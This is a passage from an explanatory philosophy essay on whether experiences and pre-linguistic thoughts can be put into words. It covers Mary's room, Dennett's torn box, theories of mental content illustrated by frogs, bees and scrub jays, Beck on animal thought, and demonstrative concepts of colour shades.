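Jackson replied by imagining that Mary had once heard a lecture on whether we can know anything about other minds. After seeing her first tomato, she thinks she now knows more about other people's experiences. Then she remembers the lecture and worries that she is generalising from her own case alone. She seems to be wondering whether something is true, not whether she can imagine or recognise red, since she knows that she can.

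Cath (2024), in *Knowing What It Is Like*, reaches a similar conclusion from the way people talk. Mary might say that she had always wondered what seeing red is like, and that now she knows. To wonder is to want the answer to a question, and an answer is true or false. A defender of Lewis could say that "knowing what it is like" also has a second sense, knowing an experience much as one might know a city, and that abilities explain this sense. Cath thinks abilities may explain it, but that Mary also learns the answer to her question.

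The philosopher Earl Conee describes a Mary who has no visual imagination. She seems to know what it is like to see red while she is looking at the tomato, although she could not picture the colour with her eyes shut. Laurence Nemirow, who had proposed his own ability theory, answered that she may not know what it is like if she cannot imagine colour. This seems wrong, because if someone asked her what red was like, she could find the answer by looking at the tomato.

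It may be a mistake to read Lewis as denying that Mary learns that something is the case. Schwarz notes in *What the Ability Hypothesis Is Not* that nearly everyone who writes about Lewis reads him this way, and argues that they misunderstand what Lewis meant by "information". Perhaps Mary can come to know that seeing red is like *this* without learning any fact that her textbooks left out.

### A new concept for an old fact

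A person who lacks the concept of H₂O can know that there is water in a glass without knowing that there is H₂O in it, although these are the same fact. Supporters of the *phenomenal concept strategy* think that Mary is in a similar position. In her room she can think about seeing red only in scientific terms, as a certain state of the brain. On her release she acquires a *phenomenal concept* of the same state. People normally have to be in a state to acquire a phenomenal concept of it, perhaps because they use the experience itself, or a memory of it, to think about experiences of that kind. This would explain why no lecture could have given Mary the concept.

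Nagel had already suggested why an experience and a brain state might seem to be two things even if they are one. We imagine an experience by putting ourselves into a state like it, but we imagine a brain state by putting ourselves into a state like that of someone looking at a brain. Since we can do either without the other, it seems that the experience could occur without the brain state, whether or not it really could.

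Jackson points out that, on her release, Mary will not say she could have worked all this out by making a few more inferences. The phenomenal concept strategy can explain this, because no amount of inference would have supplied the concept she lacked.

It is harder to explain why the new concept is so informative. When people learned that water is H₂O, they discovered that the liquid they knew by its look and taste had a certain chemical composition. They had two concepts of water because they knew it by two sets of features. Mary's new concept seems to pick out the experience by how it feels. If how it feels is a further feature that her science left out, then she has learned a new fact. Supporters of the strategy answer that a phenomenal concept picks out the experience directly, not through a further feature. But if the concept does this and has no links to anything Mary knew before, it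 is puzzling that she can use it to understand, for instance, why her friends thought her so deprived.

On this view, whether Mary has learned new content depends on what counts as the same content. If thoughts have the same content whenever the same fact makes them true, her textbooks had already expressed what she learns. If the concepts in a thought are part of its content, what she learns is new, and no sentence could have conveyed it to her in the room.

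### "Red is like this"

Suppose Mary looks at the tomato and says, "Red is like this," while an assistant who has never seen colours listens from inside the room. He learns that she is having an experience and that she takes it to be typical of seeing red. For him, "this" works much like "the shade I saw at noon", since he would have heard the same words if she had mistaken a lime for the tomato. A passer-by with ordinary colour vision can look at the tomato and know what she means, if it looks much the same to both of them.

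*Is Phenomenal Knowledge Expressible?* discusses an argument based on cases like the assistant's. According to the argument, if Mary knows that something is the case, she should be able to pass this knowledge on in full. Since she cannot tell the assistant what red is like, her knowledge must be of some other kind. Katalin Farkas objected in 2023 that a person might express such knowledge perfectly well to herself without being able to communicate it to anyone else. *Is Phenomenal Knowledge Expressible?* replies that the word "this" does not adequately capture the experience, or that the speaker does not fully understand the concept she is using, or does not have one.

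Farkas's objection is the more convincing. A word can refer to a thing without capturing everything about it, just as a person can point at a painting and say "this" without taking in all its details. Mary can also check her use of "this" by looking at the tomato again and comparing what she says with what other people say about it, whereas the diarist in Wittgenstein's example has only his own impression to go on when he writes "S".

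Conee thinks that Mary could have had this knowledge even in her room. She could have pointed to someone looking at a tomato and truly said, "Red is like *that*." But when she says "So *this* is what it's like" after her release, she would hardly think she was repeating something she already knew. Her words refer to the same experience in both sentences, and so does the phrase "the experience people have when they look at ripe tomatoes", but what she understands by them differs.

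Mary's sentence therefore seems to express what she has learned, both to herself and to people who have seen red. If so, the content is not strongly inexpressible. Words cannot convey it to the assistant while he stays in the room, though Cath argues that knowing what an experience is like comes in degrees, and that people can learn part of it from testimony.

### Dennett's torn box

Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher, argued in "Quining Qualia" (1988) that experiences are hard to describe because they are complex. He imagines that he has never heard an osprey but has read in a bird book that its cry is a series of short, sharp whistles that sounds annoyed. That description lets him rule out many birds. When he hears an osprey, he finds that the description was accurate and that he could not improve on it, though it would also have fit many other sounds.

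Dennett compares this with a trick that spies used to identify one another. They tore a cardboard Jell-O box in two, and each kept one half. The torn edge is too intricate for anyone to make another piece that fits it, or to describe easily. The only practical way to say what shape one half has is to hold up the other half and say "the shape that fits this". Dennett thinks we do something similar when we concentrate on an experience and call it "this". In his view, we are referring to a property of the osprey's cry using the only thing that reliably detects it, our own nervous system.

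The shape of the torn edge is an ordinary physical property, and a person with a microscope and enough patience could describe it. Dennett likewise thinks that people can learn to describe much that first seems indescribable. Someone who plucks the lowest string of a guitar may hear a single, unanalysable sound. If they pluck it again while touching it lightly at the octave fret, they hear a higher, purer note. When they then pluck the open string again, they can hear that higher note within the original sound. Dennett says that people always have some limit to what they can describe, but it does not follow that any part of experience is absolutely indescribable. He concludes that there are no qualia, if "qualia" means private qualities that cannot be expressed even in principle.

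The torn box explains well why it is hard to describe a voice or the taste of a wine. It does not explain Mary's position, because she already has the complete description. Dennett answers that she would learn nothing. If her captors tried to trick her by showing her a blue banana as her first coloured object, she would notice at once that it was the wrong colour, since she knows exactly how blue things affect her brain and what they would dispose her to think and say. He believes that people who disagree imagine someone who knows a great deal about colour, when they are supposed to imagine someone who knows everything about it.

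Mary might well recognise the trick, but this shows only that she could identify the experience once she was having it. She might still be surprised by what it was like. By contrast, someone who has measured every notch in one half of the torn box learns nothing more about its shape by fitting the other half to it. *The Qualities of Qualia* (de Léon, 1997) defends the traditional view of qualia, including their inexpressibility, against Dennett. The disagreement is partly about whether a complete description of an experience is like a complete description of a torn edge, and Dennett assumes in his comparison that it is.

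### Mystical experience

Mystics often describe their experience as having no parts, so complexity is not a promising explanation of why it cannot be put into words. The philosopher Walter Stace argued that concepts need several distinct things to apply to, so they cannot apply to an experience of complete unity. Gäb (2024), in *Mystical ineffability*, rejects this argument. A person in a completely dark room sees only undivided blackness, but can still call it black because they have seen black things elsewhere.

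Gäb thinks that mystical experiences are inexpressible because of how mystics are conscious, rather than what they are conscious of. Someone who sees a cup of coffee is ordinarily aware that they are the one seeing it, but mystics often report that the self disappears. Gäb argues that without a subject there is no object either, just as nobody can be a mother without a child. The experience still has content, but it does not present anything as an object. Since people can apply concepts only to objects of consciousness, mystics cannot apply them to what they experience, and so cannot put it into words.

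Gäb finds it significant that mystics have not got better at describing their experiences in over two thousand years. Someone in love for the first time may also be lost for words, but usually finds some with practice. He also cites brain imaging of people who had taken the psychedelic drug psilocybin. It linked a stronger feeling of having no self to less activity in the default mode network, a set of brain areas that he associates with the self. This supports the claim that the self seems to disappear, but not the claim that concepts then have nothing to apply to.

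The argument is more convincing about the experience while it lasts than about what a mystic can say afterwards. During the experience, a mystic could not think "it is like *this*", because that would mean attending to the experience as an object. But the next day they can remember the experience and think about it like any other, and Gäb himself describes it as a state without a subject. He would need to show that no later description could express what the experience presented. It is also hard to see how anyone could learn something true about God or the world from a state that presents no objects, as many mystics believe they have.

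### Art

People sometimes feel that a piece of music has told them something important that they cannot put into words. Under the strict definition in *Aesthetic Ineffability* (Jonas, 2016), a work of art or an experience of it is inexpressible only if no possible sentence that humans could understand literally entails its content. The American philosopher Susanne Langer made a claim of this sort about works of art, which she thought express feelings in a form that literal language cannot match.

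The philosopher William Kennick replied that there is no mystery. Pictures have colour and balance, which sentences lack, but this does not mean that pictures state something sentences cannot. Jonas accepts that much of what resists description in art does so for the same reasons as ordinary sights and sounds. But she thinks Kennick does not explain why art seems so *meaningful*, when a red wall is just as hard to describe and nobody feels that it has revealed anything.

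Roger Scruton explained why art can seem to have an inexpressible meaning by comparing it to empathy. Siegfried has never felt fear, but he knows how other people describe it. If he watches a frightened person's face and imagines being in their place, he may come to know what fear is like without learning any new truth. Scruton thought that music can acquaint listeners with emotions in the same way. Jonas objects that newspaper reports about refugees can also produce empathy, yet readers do not usually feel that the reports have an inexpressible meaning.

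Jonas proposes that in such moments people become acquainted with their own self, and she extends this explanation to religious experiences. Gäb thinks that mystical experiences are inexpressible because the self disappears, so he and Jonas can hardly both be right about the same experiences. A simpler possibility is that music can produce a feeling much like understanding when there is nothing to understand, which would explain why listeners can't say what they understood. Jonas herself says that the feeling music produces is similar to the feeling of understanding something.

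### Illness

People often describe serious illness as inexpressible too. In *Breaking the silence on illness*, Carel considers two common reasons for this view: that illness is too traumatic to talk about coherently, and that an experience such as waking up in intensive care is too far from ordinary life for shared words to fit it.

*Is illness ineffable? (2026)* calls illness *totally* inexpressible for people who can neither understand their own experience nor share it, and *partially* inexpressible for those who understand it but cannot share it. The paper argues that total inexpressibility occurs in only a few cases, and that partial inexpressibility is more common and easier to reduce.

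Many of the obstacles to communicating what illness is like have little to do with the limits of language. Carel, in *Suffering, Ineffability and Radical Bodily Doubt*, writes that other people often expect the sick to be positive, and may dismiss what a patient says even when the patient has found the right words. Patients in intensive care are often unconscious or physically unable to speak. Carel accepts that a person may have to go through some parts of an illness to understand them fully, as Mary had to see red. But concepts can help with other parts. Healthy people trust, almost without noticing, that their legs will carry them and their lungs will give them enough oxygen, and Carel calls the loss of this confidence "bodily doubt".

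According to *Is illness ineffable?*, uncritically accepting claims that illness can't be put into words can harm patients by undermining their agency and interests. A doctor who assumes that nobody can describe an illness has little reason to ask about it. Yet a patient can explain, for example, that before every walk they have to work out how far they can go and whether the path will be too steep. A healthy doctor may not know what it is like to live that way, but can understand the explanation and consider it when deciding on treatment.

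## How a brain state can be about the world before there are words

Mary could read and argue long before she saw anything red. Frogs, honeybees and young infants can do neither, but states of their brains guide them to flies, flowers and hidden toys. If these states have content, their owners have no words for it. A theory of such content has to explain what makes a state about one thing and not another, and how the state can be wrong. The second requirement matters because a belief that it is sunny would not be about the weather if nothing, not even rain, could make it false.

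### The frog and the fly

Philosophers have used the frog for decades to test their theories of how a brain state can be about the world. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) recorded from single fibres of a frog's optic nerve while they used magnets to move objects in front of its eye. One group of fibres fired when a small dark object moved into view, but not when the light changed or a straight edge went past. These fibres did not respond when the team waved a colour photograph of grass and flowers at the frog. They fired strongly when a fly-sized object moved across the photograph, but not when the object was fixed to the photograph and both moved together. Lettvin and his colleagues were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers".

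A frog will starve among insects that keep still, and will leap at any small thing that moves like an insect. Suppose a lead pellet rolls past, nerve fibres fire in response, and the frog snaps at it. The frog has made a mistake if its brain state means "fly" or "food", but not if the state means "small dark moving thing".

### Reliable correlation

The simplest theory is that a state represents whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) describes a crude version, on which a state R represents that an F is present if and only if Fs, and nothing else, cause R. On this version, a state can never be mistaken, because anything that causes it becomes part of what it represents. If pellets as well as flies make the fibres fire, the state means "fly or pellet", which is true when a pellet rolls past. Philosophers call this the disjunction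 problem.

The American philosopher Fred Dretske held that a state R *indicates* a condition C only if C obtains and, given normal background conditions, the probability of C given R is 1. A state therefore cannot indicate something false, but a representation can be wrong. To allow for such errors, Dretske proposed that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating. A fuel gauge has the function of indicating how much petrol is in the tank, and it keeps that function when the needle sticks and the reading is wrong. In animals, such functions come from natural selection or learning.

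Dretske saw that this does not settle which condition a state represents. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north and so down into the oxygen-free mud they need. A bar magnet held above them can draw them up, away from the mud, and kill them. The bacteria's magnets have then misrepresented where the mud is if their function is to indicate oxygen-free mud, but not if their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. The frog presents the same difficulty. A fly reflects light, the light forms a pattern on the retina, and the pattern makes the fibres fire, so the firing indicates the fly, the light and the pattern.

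In 1986 Dretske argued that a creature can represent a distant thing only if it can learn any number of new ways to detect it. A dog can learn that dinner is coming from a smell, the sound of a tin or the time of day, and these signs have nothing in common except that they indicate dinner. But this view would mean that inborn perceptual systems, including those of humans, represent nothing definite, and Dretske later seems to have dropped it as a general requirement.

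### Biological function

Ruth Millikan looks instead at how the rest of the animal uses the state. A frog's visual system produces a signal, and the mechanism that shoots out the tongue responds to it. Millikan asks what had to be true on the past occasions when this mechanism helped frogs survive. Snapping fed them only if there was food in front of them, so the signal means "frog food here, now", and the frog is mistaken when it snaps at the pellet. The theory also covers signals between animals. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive. Diving helps them only if there is danger, so the splash means danger, even if many splashes are false alarms.

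Karen Neander argues that the signal means something small, dark and moving, because natural selection favoured frogs whose eyes responded to such things. Selection can favour only responses that some animals actually have, and no frog's eye has ever responded to nutritional value as such. Nor does the signal mean a pattern of light, because the eye responds to the light as a means of responding to the object, and not the other way round. On this theory, snapping at the pellet is no mistake, but a frog with brain damage that snaps at the experimenter's hand misrepresents it. Manolo Martínez argues instead that the signal refers to the natural kind that explains why being small, dark, moving and nutritious so often go together.

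| | What settles the content | What the frog's state means | Is snapping at a pellet a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Crude causal theory** | Whatever causes the state | Fly, pellet or anything else that sets it off | No |
| **Millikan** | What had to be there for the response to help | Frog food | Yes |
| **Neander** | What natural selection favoured responding to | Something small, dark and moving | No |
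| **Martínez** | The kind that explains why the features go together | A fly | Yes |

Paul Pietroski invented a case that counts against Millikan's theory. Creatures called kimu enjoy seeing red, so every morning they climb a hill to look at the sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the taste for red spreads only for that reason. On Millikan's theory, the state that red things produce in a kimu means that there are no snorf nearby. Yet a kimu might not recognise a snorf if it met one, and would walk into a group of them to see a red flag. Neander's reading, that the state means red, is more natural. But her theory covers only perception. Thoughts about tomorrow need some other account, because tomorrow cannot have caused them.

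Both theories make content depend on history. Donald Davidson imagined that particles collide by accident and form an exact physical double of him, "Swampman". The double has no ancestors and has learned nothing, so on these theories its brain states have no functions and are not about anything, even though Davidson's friends would notice no difference. Millikan and Neander accept this conclusion. They argue that people can be wrong about what content is, just as people once did not know what water is. Others avoid this conclusion by defining functions by what a trait contributes to survival now, but this raises new problems about what counts as a contribution.

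In a comment on *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, the philosopher Frances Egan argues that no correlational or functional theory picks out content as precise as people assume mental states have. That may not be a defect in the frog's case, because food, flies and small dark moving things are nearly always the same things in its pond, and nothing the frog does depends on the difference. An English speaker reporting what the frog sees has to choose between "food", "fly" and "small dark moving thing", though nothing in the frog's brain favors one over the others. English is then too precise to match the frog's state, whereas people who complain that they can't put something into words usually find words too coarse.

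### Maps in the head

The hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory, contains *place cells*. In a rat, each one fires mainly when the animal is in a particular part of its surroundings. But the cells can also fire in sequence while the rat is somewhere else, which a correlation with its current location cannot explain. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, mention work that interprets such activity in mice as an imagined path through a maze the animal has not yet explored.

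Another theory is that a set of brain states represents things by matching their structure, as a map does. Suppose a corridor has five places in a row, and a rat has one place cell for each. If cells for neighbouring places tend to activate each other, the relations among the cells match those among the places. The rat can then use the spread of activity from cell to cell to find a route. If someone blocks the corridor between the third place and the fourth, the map is wrong until the rat discovers the barrier.

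However, structural matches are too easy to find for a match alone to count as representation. Newman's argument against Russell implies that any five of the rat's teeth also match the corridor, though they do not represent it. Nicholas Shea answers that a match counts only if the animal can exploit it. One cell's tendency to set off another can affect which way the rat goes, but how someone pairs teeth with places has no effect on what the rat does.

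Even when the rat uses the relations among its cells, those relations do not fully determine what the cells represent. Five cells can be paired with five places in 120 ways, and two of these keep neighbours together, one in each direction along the corridor. The same cells would also fit any other corridor with five places. They represent this corridor, in this direction, because each cell fires when the rat is at a particular spot. A theory of maps therefore still needs correlation and function, but it can explain how an animal represents a route it has never taken, which correlation and function alone cannot.

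Honeybees seem to have brain states that are about places, even though they have no words. *Prelinguistic Thought* (Gallistel, 2011) describes an experiment in which researchers trained bees to visit one feeding place, then let them follow another bee's dance about a different one. When the bees later found the first place empty, some flew straight from there to the second, which they knew only from the dance.

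Bees can also be wrong, and it is hard to describe their mistakes without mentioning what their states are about. A returning bee dances at an angle that indicates the direction of food relative to the sun. On cloudy days, bees work out where the sun must be from the time and landmarks. One night, experimenters moved a hive from an east-west field boundary to a similar-looking one that ran north-south. The next morning was overcast. The bees flew along the new boundary as if it were the old one, found food where they expected it, and indicated the wrong direction in their dances. Their hivemates found the food anyway, because they had mistaken the boundary in the same way. Gallistel calls this a shared false belief.

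### What researchers agree on

Baker and colleagues, who include philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, identify three main uses of "representation" rather than offering a definition, which they doubt even they could all accept. Some researchers call any state that carries information a representation, so that a person's heart rate represents how excited they are. Others also require the information to be relevant to the animal's goals, or to be in a form that other parts of the brain could easily read. They often test whether it is in such a form by checking whether a weighted sum of neurons' activity is enough to recover it. Still others require the animal to use the state. To show that, an experimenter has to change the state and see whether behaviour changes too. For example, stimulating a motion-sensitive area of a monkey's brain alters the monkey's judgement of which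 way dots are moving.

These researchers therefore agree that representations carry information and that their usefulness matters, but they disagree about whether being useful is part of what makes something a representation. The review also makes clear that information alone does not explain error. A person who puts on glasses that flip the image has lost almost no information about where a cup is, but reaches to the wrong side of it. We can call this a mistake only by considering what the person is trying to do. Baker and colleagues treat it as settled that the frog's cells help it catch prey, but 67 years after the experiments, researchers still disagree about whether the cells represent food or small moving objects.

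### Davidson's case against thought without language

Davidson, who argued that we could not make sense of an untranslatable language, also doubted that animals without language have beliefs. If a dog chases a cat to an oak and barks up at the branches, people naturally say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak. In "Rational Animals" (1982), Davidson points out that the oak may also be the oldest tree in sight, and asks whether the dog thinks the cat went up the oldest tree in sight. He argues that believing something about a tree requires many other beliefs, such as that trees grow and need water. No particular one is essential, but without many of them there is no reason to say that the belief is about a tree. Stich discusses a similar case, in which a dog called Fido has a meaty bone in his dish. Fido knows nothing about skeletons, so it is doubtful that he believes there is a *bone*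 in the dish, but it is hard to say what he believes instead.

Davidson also argued that nobody can have beliefs without the concept of belief. A man who thinks there is a coin in his pocket, and then finds the pocket empty, is surprised because he realises that his belief was false. Davidson thought that people learn this contrast between what someone believes and what is true by interpreting what other people say.

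Davidson's argument that a second speaker is needed begins from the problem that troubled Dretske. When a solitary creature reacts to a fly, nothing shows whether it is reacting to the fly or to the light on its retina. If two creatures react to the fly and to each other's reactions, the fly is where the two lines of cause and effect meet. Davidson called this "triangulation" and held that only creatures who communicate can use it to fix what their thoughts are about.

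Couto (2022) argues in *Can There be Thought Without Words?* that Davidson never meant to deny that creatures without language think. On this reading, Davidson claimed only that nobody could ever confirm that they do. That is easier to accept than a denial, but it is still a strong claim about what experiments could show.

The argument about the oak is weaker than it seems. We can say *of* that tree that the dog thinks the cat is up it, without implying that the dog thinks of it as an oak, or even as a tree. That report is true, and a hearer can use it to predict where the dog will look. The dog presumably thinks of the tree in some way, and experiments could narrow this down, for example by testing which other objects the dog confuses with it. If no English phrase fits exactly, the limitation may be in English. Triangulation is unnecessary if Neander or Millikan is right, since each explains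 why a frog's state is about something in front of the frog, and not about light, without appealing to a second creature.

Experiments bear most directly on Davidson's claim about the concept of belief. Gallistel describes work on scrub jays, which bury food in thousands of places and dig it up in winter. They go first to the food they like best, unless they buried it so long ago that it will have rotted. If they learn after burying a food how fast it rots, they take that into account. A jay that was watched by another jay while burying food may come back later and bury it elsewhere, but only if it has itself stolen food.

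Infants also seem to form expectations before they can talk. In the 1980s, the psychologist Renée Baillargeon and her colleagues showed five-month-olds a screen that swung back like a drawbridge towards a box. The infants looked longer when the screen appeared to pass through the space where the hidden box stood than when it stopped at the box. Later studies with other objects make it likely that they looked longer because they expected the box to be there, and not for some simpler reason, such as a preference for one kind of movement.

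A jay's record of where it buried a worm can be wrong, combines with things the bird learns later, and guides it differently depending on what it wants to eat. Most of what people explain by talking about beliefs is of this kind. Adults who have lost most of their language through brain damage can also still reason. Davidson could say that the states of jays and infants aren't really beliefs, because neither jays nor infants think about their own beliefs. But requiring a believer to grasp the concept of belief looks more like a decision about how to use the word than a discovery about animals.

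### Beck on what animals think

The philosopher Jacob Beck accepts that animals think, but holds that people can't say precisely *what* animals think. *Can we really know what animals are thinking?* (Beck, 2019) describes a chimpanzee called Sarah. When she saw someone struggling to reach bananas, she chose a stick rather than a key, and when she saw someone stuck in a cage, she chose the key. Researchers concluded that she had concepts of intention, belief and knowledge, but others objected at once. Teaching Sarah a simple language did not settle the matter, because researchers then had to find out what her words meant.

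Beck's explanation is that we translate a sentence largely by matching its words with ours, and animal thoughts have no parts that match our words. He compares them to the *Mona Lisa*. The description "a woman smiling slyly" would fit many other paintings. A list of the colour at every point would be enough to reproduce this one, but it would describe the paint rather than the woman the painting shows.

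Animals' sense of quantity is a good test of this argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Cognition*, Beck has used the ability of pigeons to compare quantities to argue that some of their states have nonconceptual content. Many researchers think that such states are *analogue*, meaning that something in the brain increases with the quantity, as the mercury in a thermometer rises with the temperature. On a standard model, a group of n items produces a signal that varies randomly around n, with a typical error of w × n. The chance of correctly picking the larger of two groups, m and n, is then

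P = Φ( |m − n| / (w √(m² + n²)) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity falls less than z standard deviations above its average. Suppose that w is 0.15 for some pigeon. It will tell 8 grains from 16 more than 99 per cent of the time, and do just as well with 80 and 160, because only the ratio matters. With 15 and 16 it will be right about 62 per cent of the time, not much better than guessing.

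A person who can think that 8 is less than 16, and that 15 is less than 30, can also think that 15 is less than 16. The pigeon cannot reliably do this. *The Generality Constraint and the Structure of Thought* (Beck 2011) discusses the principle that mental states with conceptual content must be able to recombine. If this principle is right, the pigeon does not have the concepts fifteen and sixteen, although its brain registers both amounts.

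When the pigeon sees 16 grains, "there are sixteen grains" reports its state too precisely. "There are about sixteen" is better but leaves out how rough the estimate is. The words seem to fit poorly for a different reason than in the frog's case. The pigeon's state has a definite content, but that content is graded, favouring some numbers over others. *Contents and Vehicles in Analog Perception* (Beck 2023) argues that perception of magnitudes often has analogue content partly because the brain states that carry it are themselves analogue.

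Some language might still be able to express such content. "The number of grains is probably between 14 and 18" is about grains, not neurons, and a scientist who knew w could give the odds for every number. The pigeon has no concept of odds, but a sentence can code a state whose owner could not understand the sentence. Similarly, a measurement of how far the corners of the Mona Lisa's mouth rise would describe her face, not the paint. Thoughts also don't need word-like parts for us to translate them. A beaver's splash has none, and "danger here, now" seems to translate it quite well. Beck's argument gives a good reason to think that everyday sentences only approximate many animal thoughts, but not a good reason to think that these thoughts are strongly inexpressible.

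### Sentences, maps and magnitudes

How well a thought translates into words depends on its format. Jerry Fodor proposed in *The Language of Thought* (1975) that people think in an inner code with its own grammar, distinct from any language they speak. According to Piccinini's *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* (2025), such a code must at least have parts that work like subjects and parts that work like predicates, which combine into something like simple sentences, which in turn combine into complex ones. A thought in this format would be the easiest to put into words. At worst, speakers would have to coin a few words for parts their language had not named.

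Gallistel thinks that even jays have language-like thoughts. A jay that steals food and expects others to steal seems to represent the same action with the roles reversed, as in "I take your food" and "you take my food". Piccinini thinks that what we know about neurons rules out Fodor's version, in which the inner code is digital, like a computer's. He finds good evidence only for a looser, nondigital kind of language-like thought in humans, closely tied to the languages they speak. The evidence from jays doesn't settle whether they have language-like thoughts. They must somehow link a kind of food with a place, a time and an onlooker, but a map with labelled pins could do that too. The reversal of roles is better evidence for something like grammar, although a jay might instead have learned from stealing that food is unsafe when another jay has seen it.

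Gallistel also doubts that the difference between maps and sentences goes very deep, since computers store both in the same kind of memory. Anyone can turn a map into sentences, but the result is long. A map of 100 places shows 4,950 distances between pairs of places, and if one place moves, 99 of them change. Listing two coordinates for each place would take 200 numbers, but the reader would have to calculate every distance that the map shows at a glance. Some sentences are even harder to turn into maps. An ordinary map can show food at the pond, but it needs a special symbol to show that the food is either at the pond or at the oak, and with that symbol it begins to work like a sentence.

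An analogue magnitude is the hardest to put into words well. "About sixteen" is short but leaves out the exact spread of the estimate. A table of odds would include the spread, but most hearers would get no sense from it of how many grains there seem to be.

### Whether understanding is having the right state

Suppose Ann tells Ben, "The milk is off." On one view, Ben understands her if her words put him in a state that represents the milk as sour, and he could have been in that kind of state without any language. The philosopher John Searle's distinction between original and derived intentionality makes this view appealing. A note on the fridge has *derived* intentionality, because it is about milk only if people use those marks to write about milk. Ben's thought is about milk without anyone having to interpret it, so its intentionality is *original*. On this view, a sentence has no meaning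 until it connects with a mental state that already has content.

Searle defended a related view in 1980 with a thought experiment. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a book of instructions in English. People pass him questions in Chinese, and by matching the shapes of the characters he passes back answers as good as a native speaker's. He understands none of the Chinese, and Searle concludes that manipulating words correctly is not enough for understanding them. Baker and colleagues similarly think it plausible that a system could have representations in all three of their senses of the word and still not understand the world it represents.

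Philosophers who follow Wittgenstein think that understanding a sentence consists in being able to do things with it. Suppose Ann tells Ben that the milk is off. He vividly pictures a sour carton, then pours the milk into her coffee and, when asked, says it is fit to drink. He did not understand her, despite the picture. If he had pictured nothing and poured the milk down the sink, nobody would doubt that he understood. Searle can reply that the picture was the wrong mental state, and that a real belief that the milk was sour would have stopped Ben from pouring it into the coffee. But then the belief is the right state partly because of what it leads Ben to do.

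The man in the room is not a counterexample to this view, because he can reply to Chinese sentences but cannot do the other things Chinese speakers do with them. If someone passes him a note in Chinese saying that his milk has spoiled, he will send back a suitable reply and still drink the milk. Millikan's theory goes further and treats sentences much like beaver splashes and bee dances, as signals whose content depends on how speakers and hearers have successfully used them. On her theory, a sentence does not simply get its content from the private state of the person who utters it.

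Many sentences also have no plausible counterpart in a creature without language. "There may be no milk next Tuesday" involves possibility, absence and a calendar, and it is hard to see what map or magnitude could represent them all. A pre-linguistic state can represent more of the content of "The milk is in the fridge". If Ben has a map of Ann's kitchen in his head, he can walk to the fridge in the dark. A guest who has never been in the kitchen would have to turn on the light and look for a fridge, but understands the sentence just as well as Ben does.

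## Perception finer than vocabulary

"The milk is in the fridge" leaves out almost everything Ben sees when he opens the fridge door, including the exact white of the milk. In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), the philosopher Gareth Evans doubted that people have a concept for every shade they can tell apart. Christopher Peacocke and others developed this doubt into an argument that perception has *nonconceptual content*, which a mental state can have even if the person in that state lacks the concepts needed to specify it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* gives the example of two very similar colour chips, red₂₇ and red₂₉. Someone who is not a colour expert can see that they differ, but can judge only that both are red. If her experience represents each chip's specific shade, and she has no concept of either shade, her experience represents more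 than she has concepts for.

Peacocke made a related point about distance. A person sees a tree as a definite distance away, but not as a certain number of feet or metres away.

### Counting shades and colour words

Published estimates of how many colours people can tell apart range from about 1.7 million to 10 million, according to Lee, Vazirian and colleagues (2024) in *A psychophysical analysis of the discernible palette for colour names*. English has only eleven basic colour words: black, white, red, green, yellow, blue, pink, grey, brown, orange and purple.

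To find out how many shades one word covers, Lee and colleagues asked 31 people to choose three colours on a screen for each of nine colour words, making the three as different from one another as possible while still fitting the word. The team then calculated how many distinguishable colours fit in the region enclosed by everyone's choices. They found roughly 30,000 reds, more than 150,000 greens and fewer than 4,000 greys. These figures are rough because one person's unusual idea of green can enlarge the whole region. When the team repeated the exercise online for pink, they found about 40 per cent more pinks than before.

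Comparing millions of shades with eleven words exaggerates the gap, since people can also describe shades with phrases. Mandik (2011) points out in *Color-consciousness conceptualism* that someone who doesn't know the word "vermilion" can still think of a shade as redder than orange and more orange than blood.

The gap also doesn't show that any shade is strongly inexpressible. Levinson and Majid mention that the Vatican has kept a set of 30,000 labelled colour chips since the 1500s for reproducing mosaics. Each label codes a shade, and labels could be added for the rest. But hardly anyone could label a mosaic's shades correctly without the chips, and Evans's argument is about what people can think and say unaided, not what a language could code.

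### "That shade"

John McDowell replied to Evans in *Mind and World* (1994) that a person looking at red₂₇ does have a concept of it, which she can express by saying "that shade". Philosophers call this a *demonstrative concept*, because she uses the sample in front of her to pick out what she means. The concept seems to be exactly as fine as her experience. McDowell needed concepts this fine because he thought an experience can give someone a reason to believe something only if its content is conceptual.

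Peacocke objected to the use of the general concept "shade", and McDowell then changed the phrase to "coloured thus" (Bermúdez and Cahen 2024, *Notes to Nonconceptual Mental Content*). The phrase must also refer to the colour as it looks. In *Demonstrative Concepts and Experience*, Kelly (2001) gives the example of a colour chip seen through a fog that gradually clears. The chip's colour stays the same but looks different from one minute to the next, so a phrase that referred only to the colour would miss the change.

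McDowell thought that a use of "that shade" expresses a concept only if the person can go on thinking about the shade after the sample has gone, even if only briefly. Bill Brewer, who defends a similar view, agrees. They think that a thought is about the thing that makes it true only if the thought could occur without that thing.

Kelly accepts this requirement for a different reason, and uses it to argue against them. Suppose a man can always see that a triangle and a square are different shapes. An examiner then shows him the same triangle ten times and asks each time whether it is the shape that was on his left before. He says yes five times and no five times. Kelly thinks we would have to conclude that the man has no concept of "that shape", and proposes that nobody has a demonstrative concept unless they can reliably apply it again.

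The same thing could happen to someone comparing two paint chips in similar greens. She decides that one is better for the bedroom, then drops both. When she picks them up, she can see that they differ but doesn't know which one she preferred. She saw the difference between the shades, but she can't apply "that shade" again, so by McDowell's own standard she did not have the concept.

Diana Raffman had made a similar argument in 1995 from experiments on memory. Many pairs of colours are easy to tell apart side by side but not when one follows the other, even after a short delay. Mandik reconstructs the argument using two such blues:

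1. A person who sees the first blue and then the second has a different experience each time.
2. To have a concept of the first blue, she must be able to remember it when she sees the second.
3. She cannot tell the two apart in succession, so she has not remembered the first blue.
4. Therefore, she experienced the first blue without having a concept of it.

Raffman's version does not depend on an imaginary person with an unusually poor memory, since it applies to nearly everyone.

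### Whether a concept has to last

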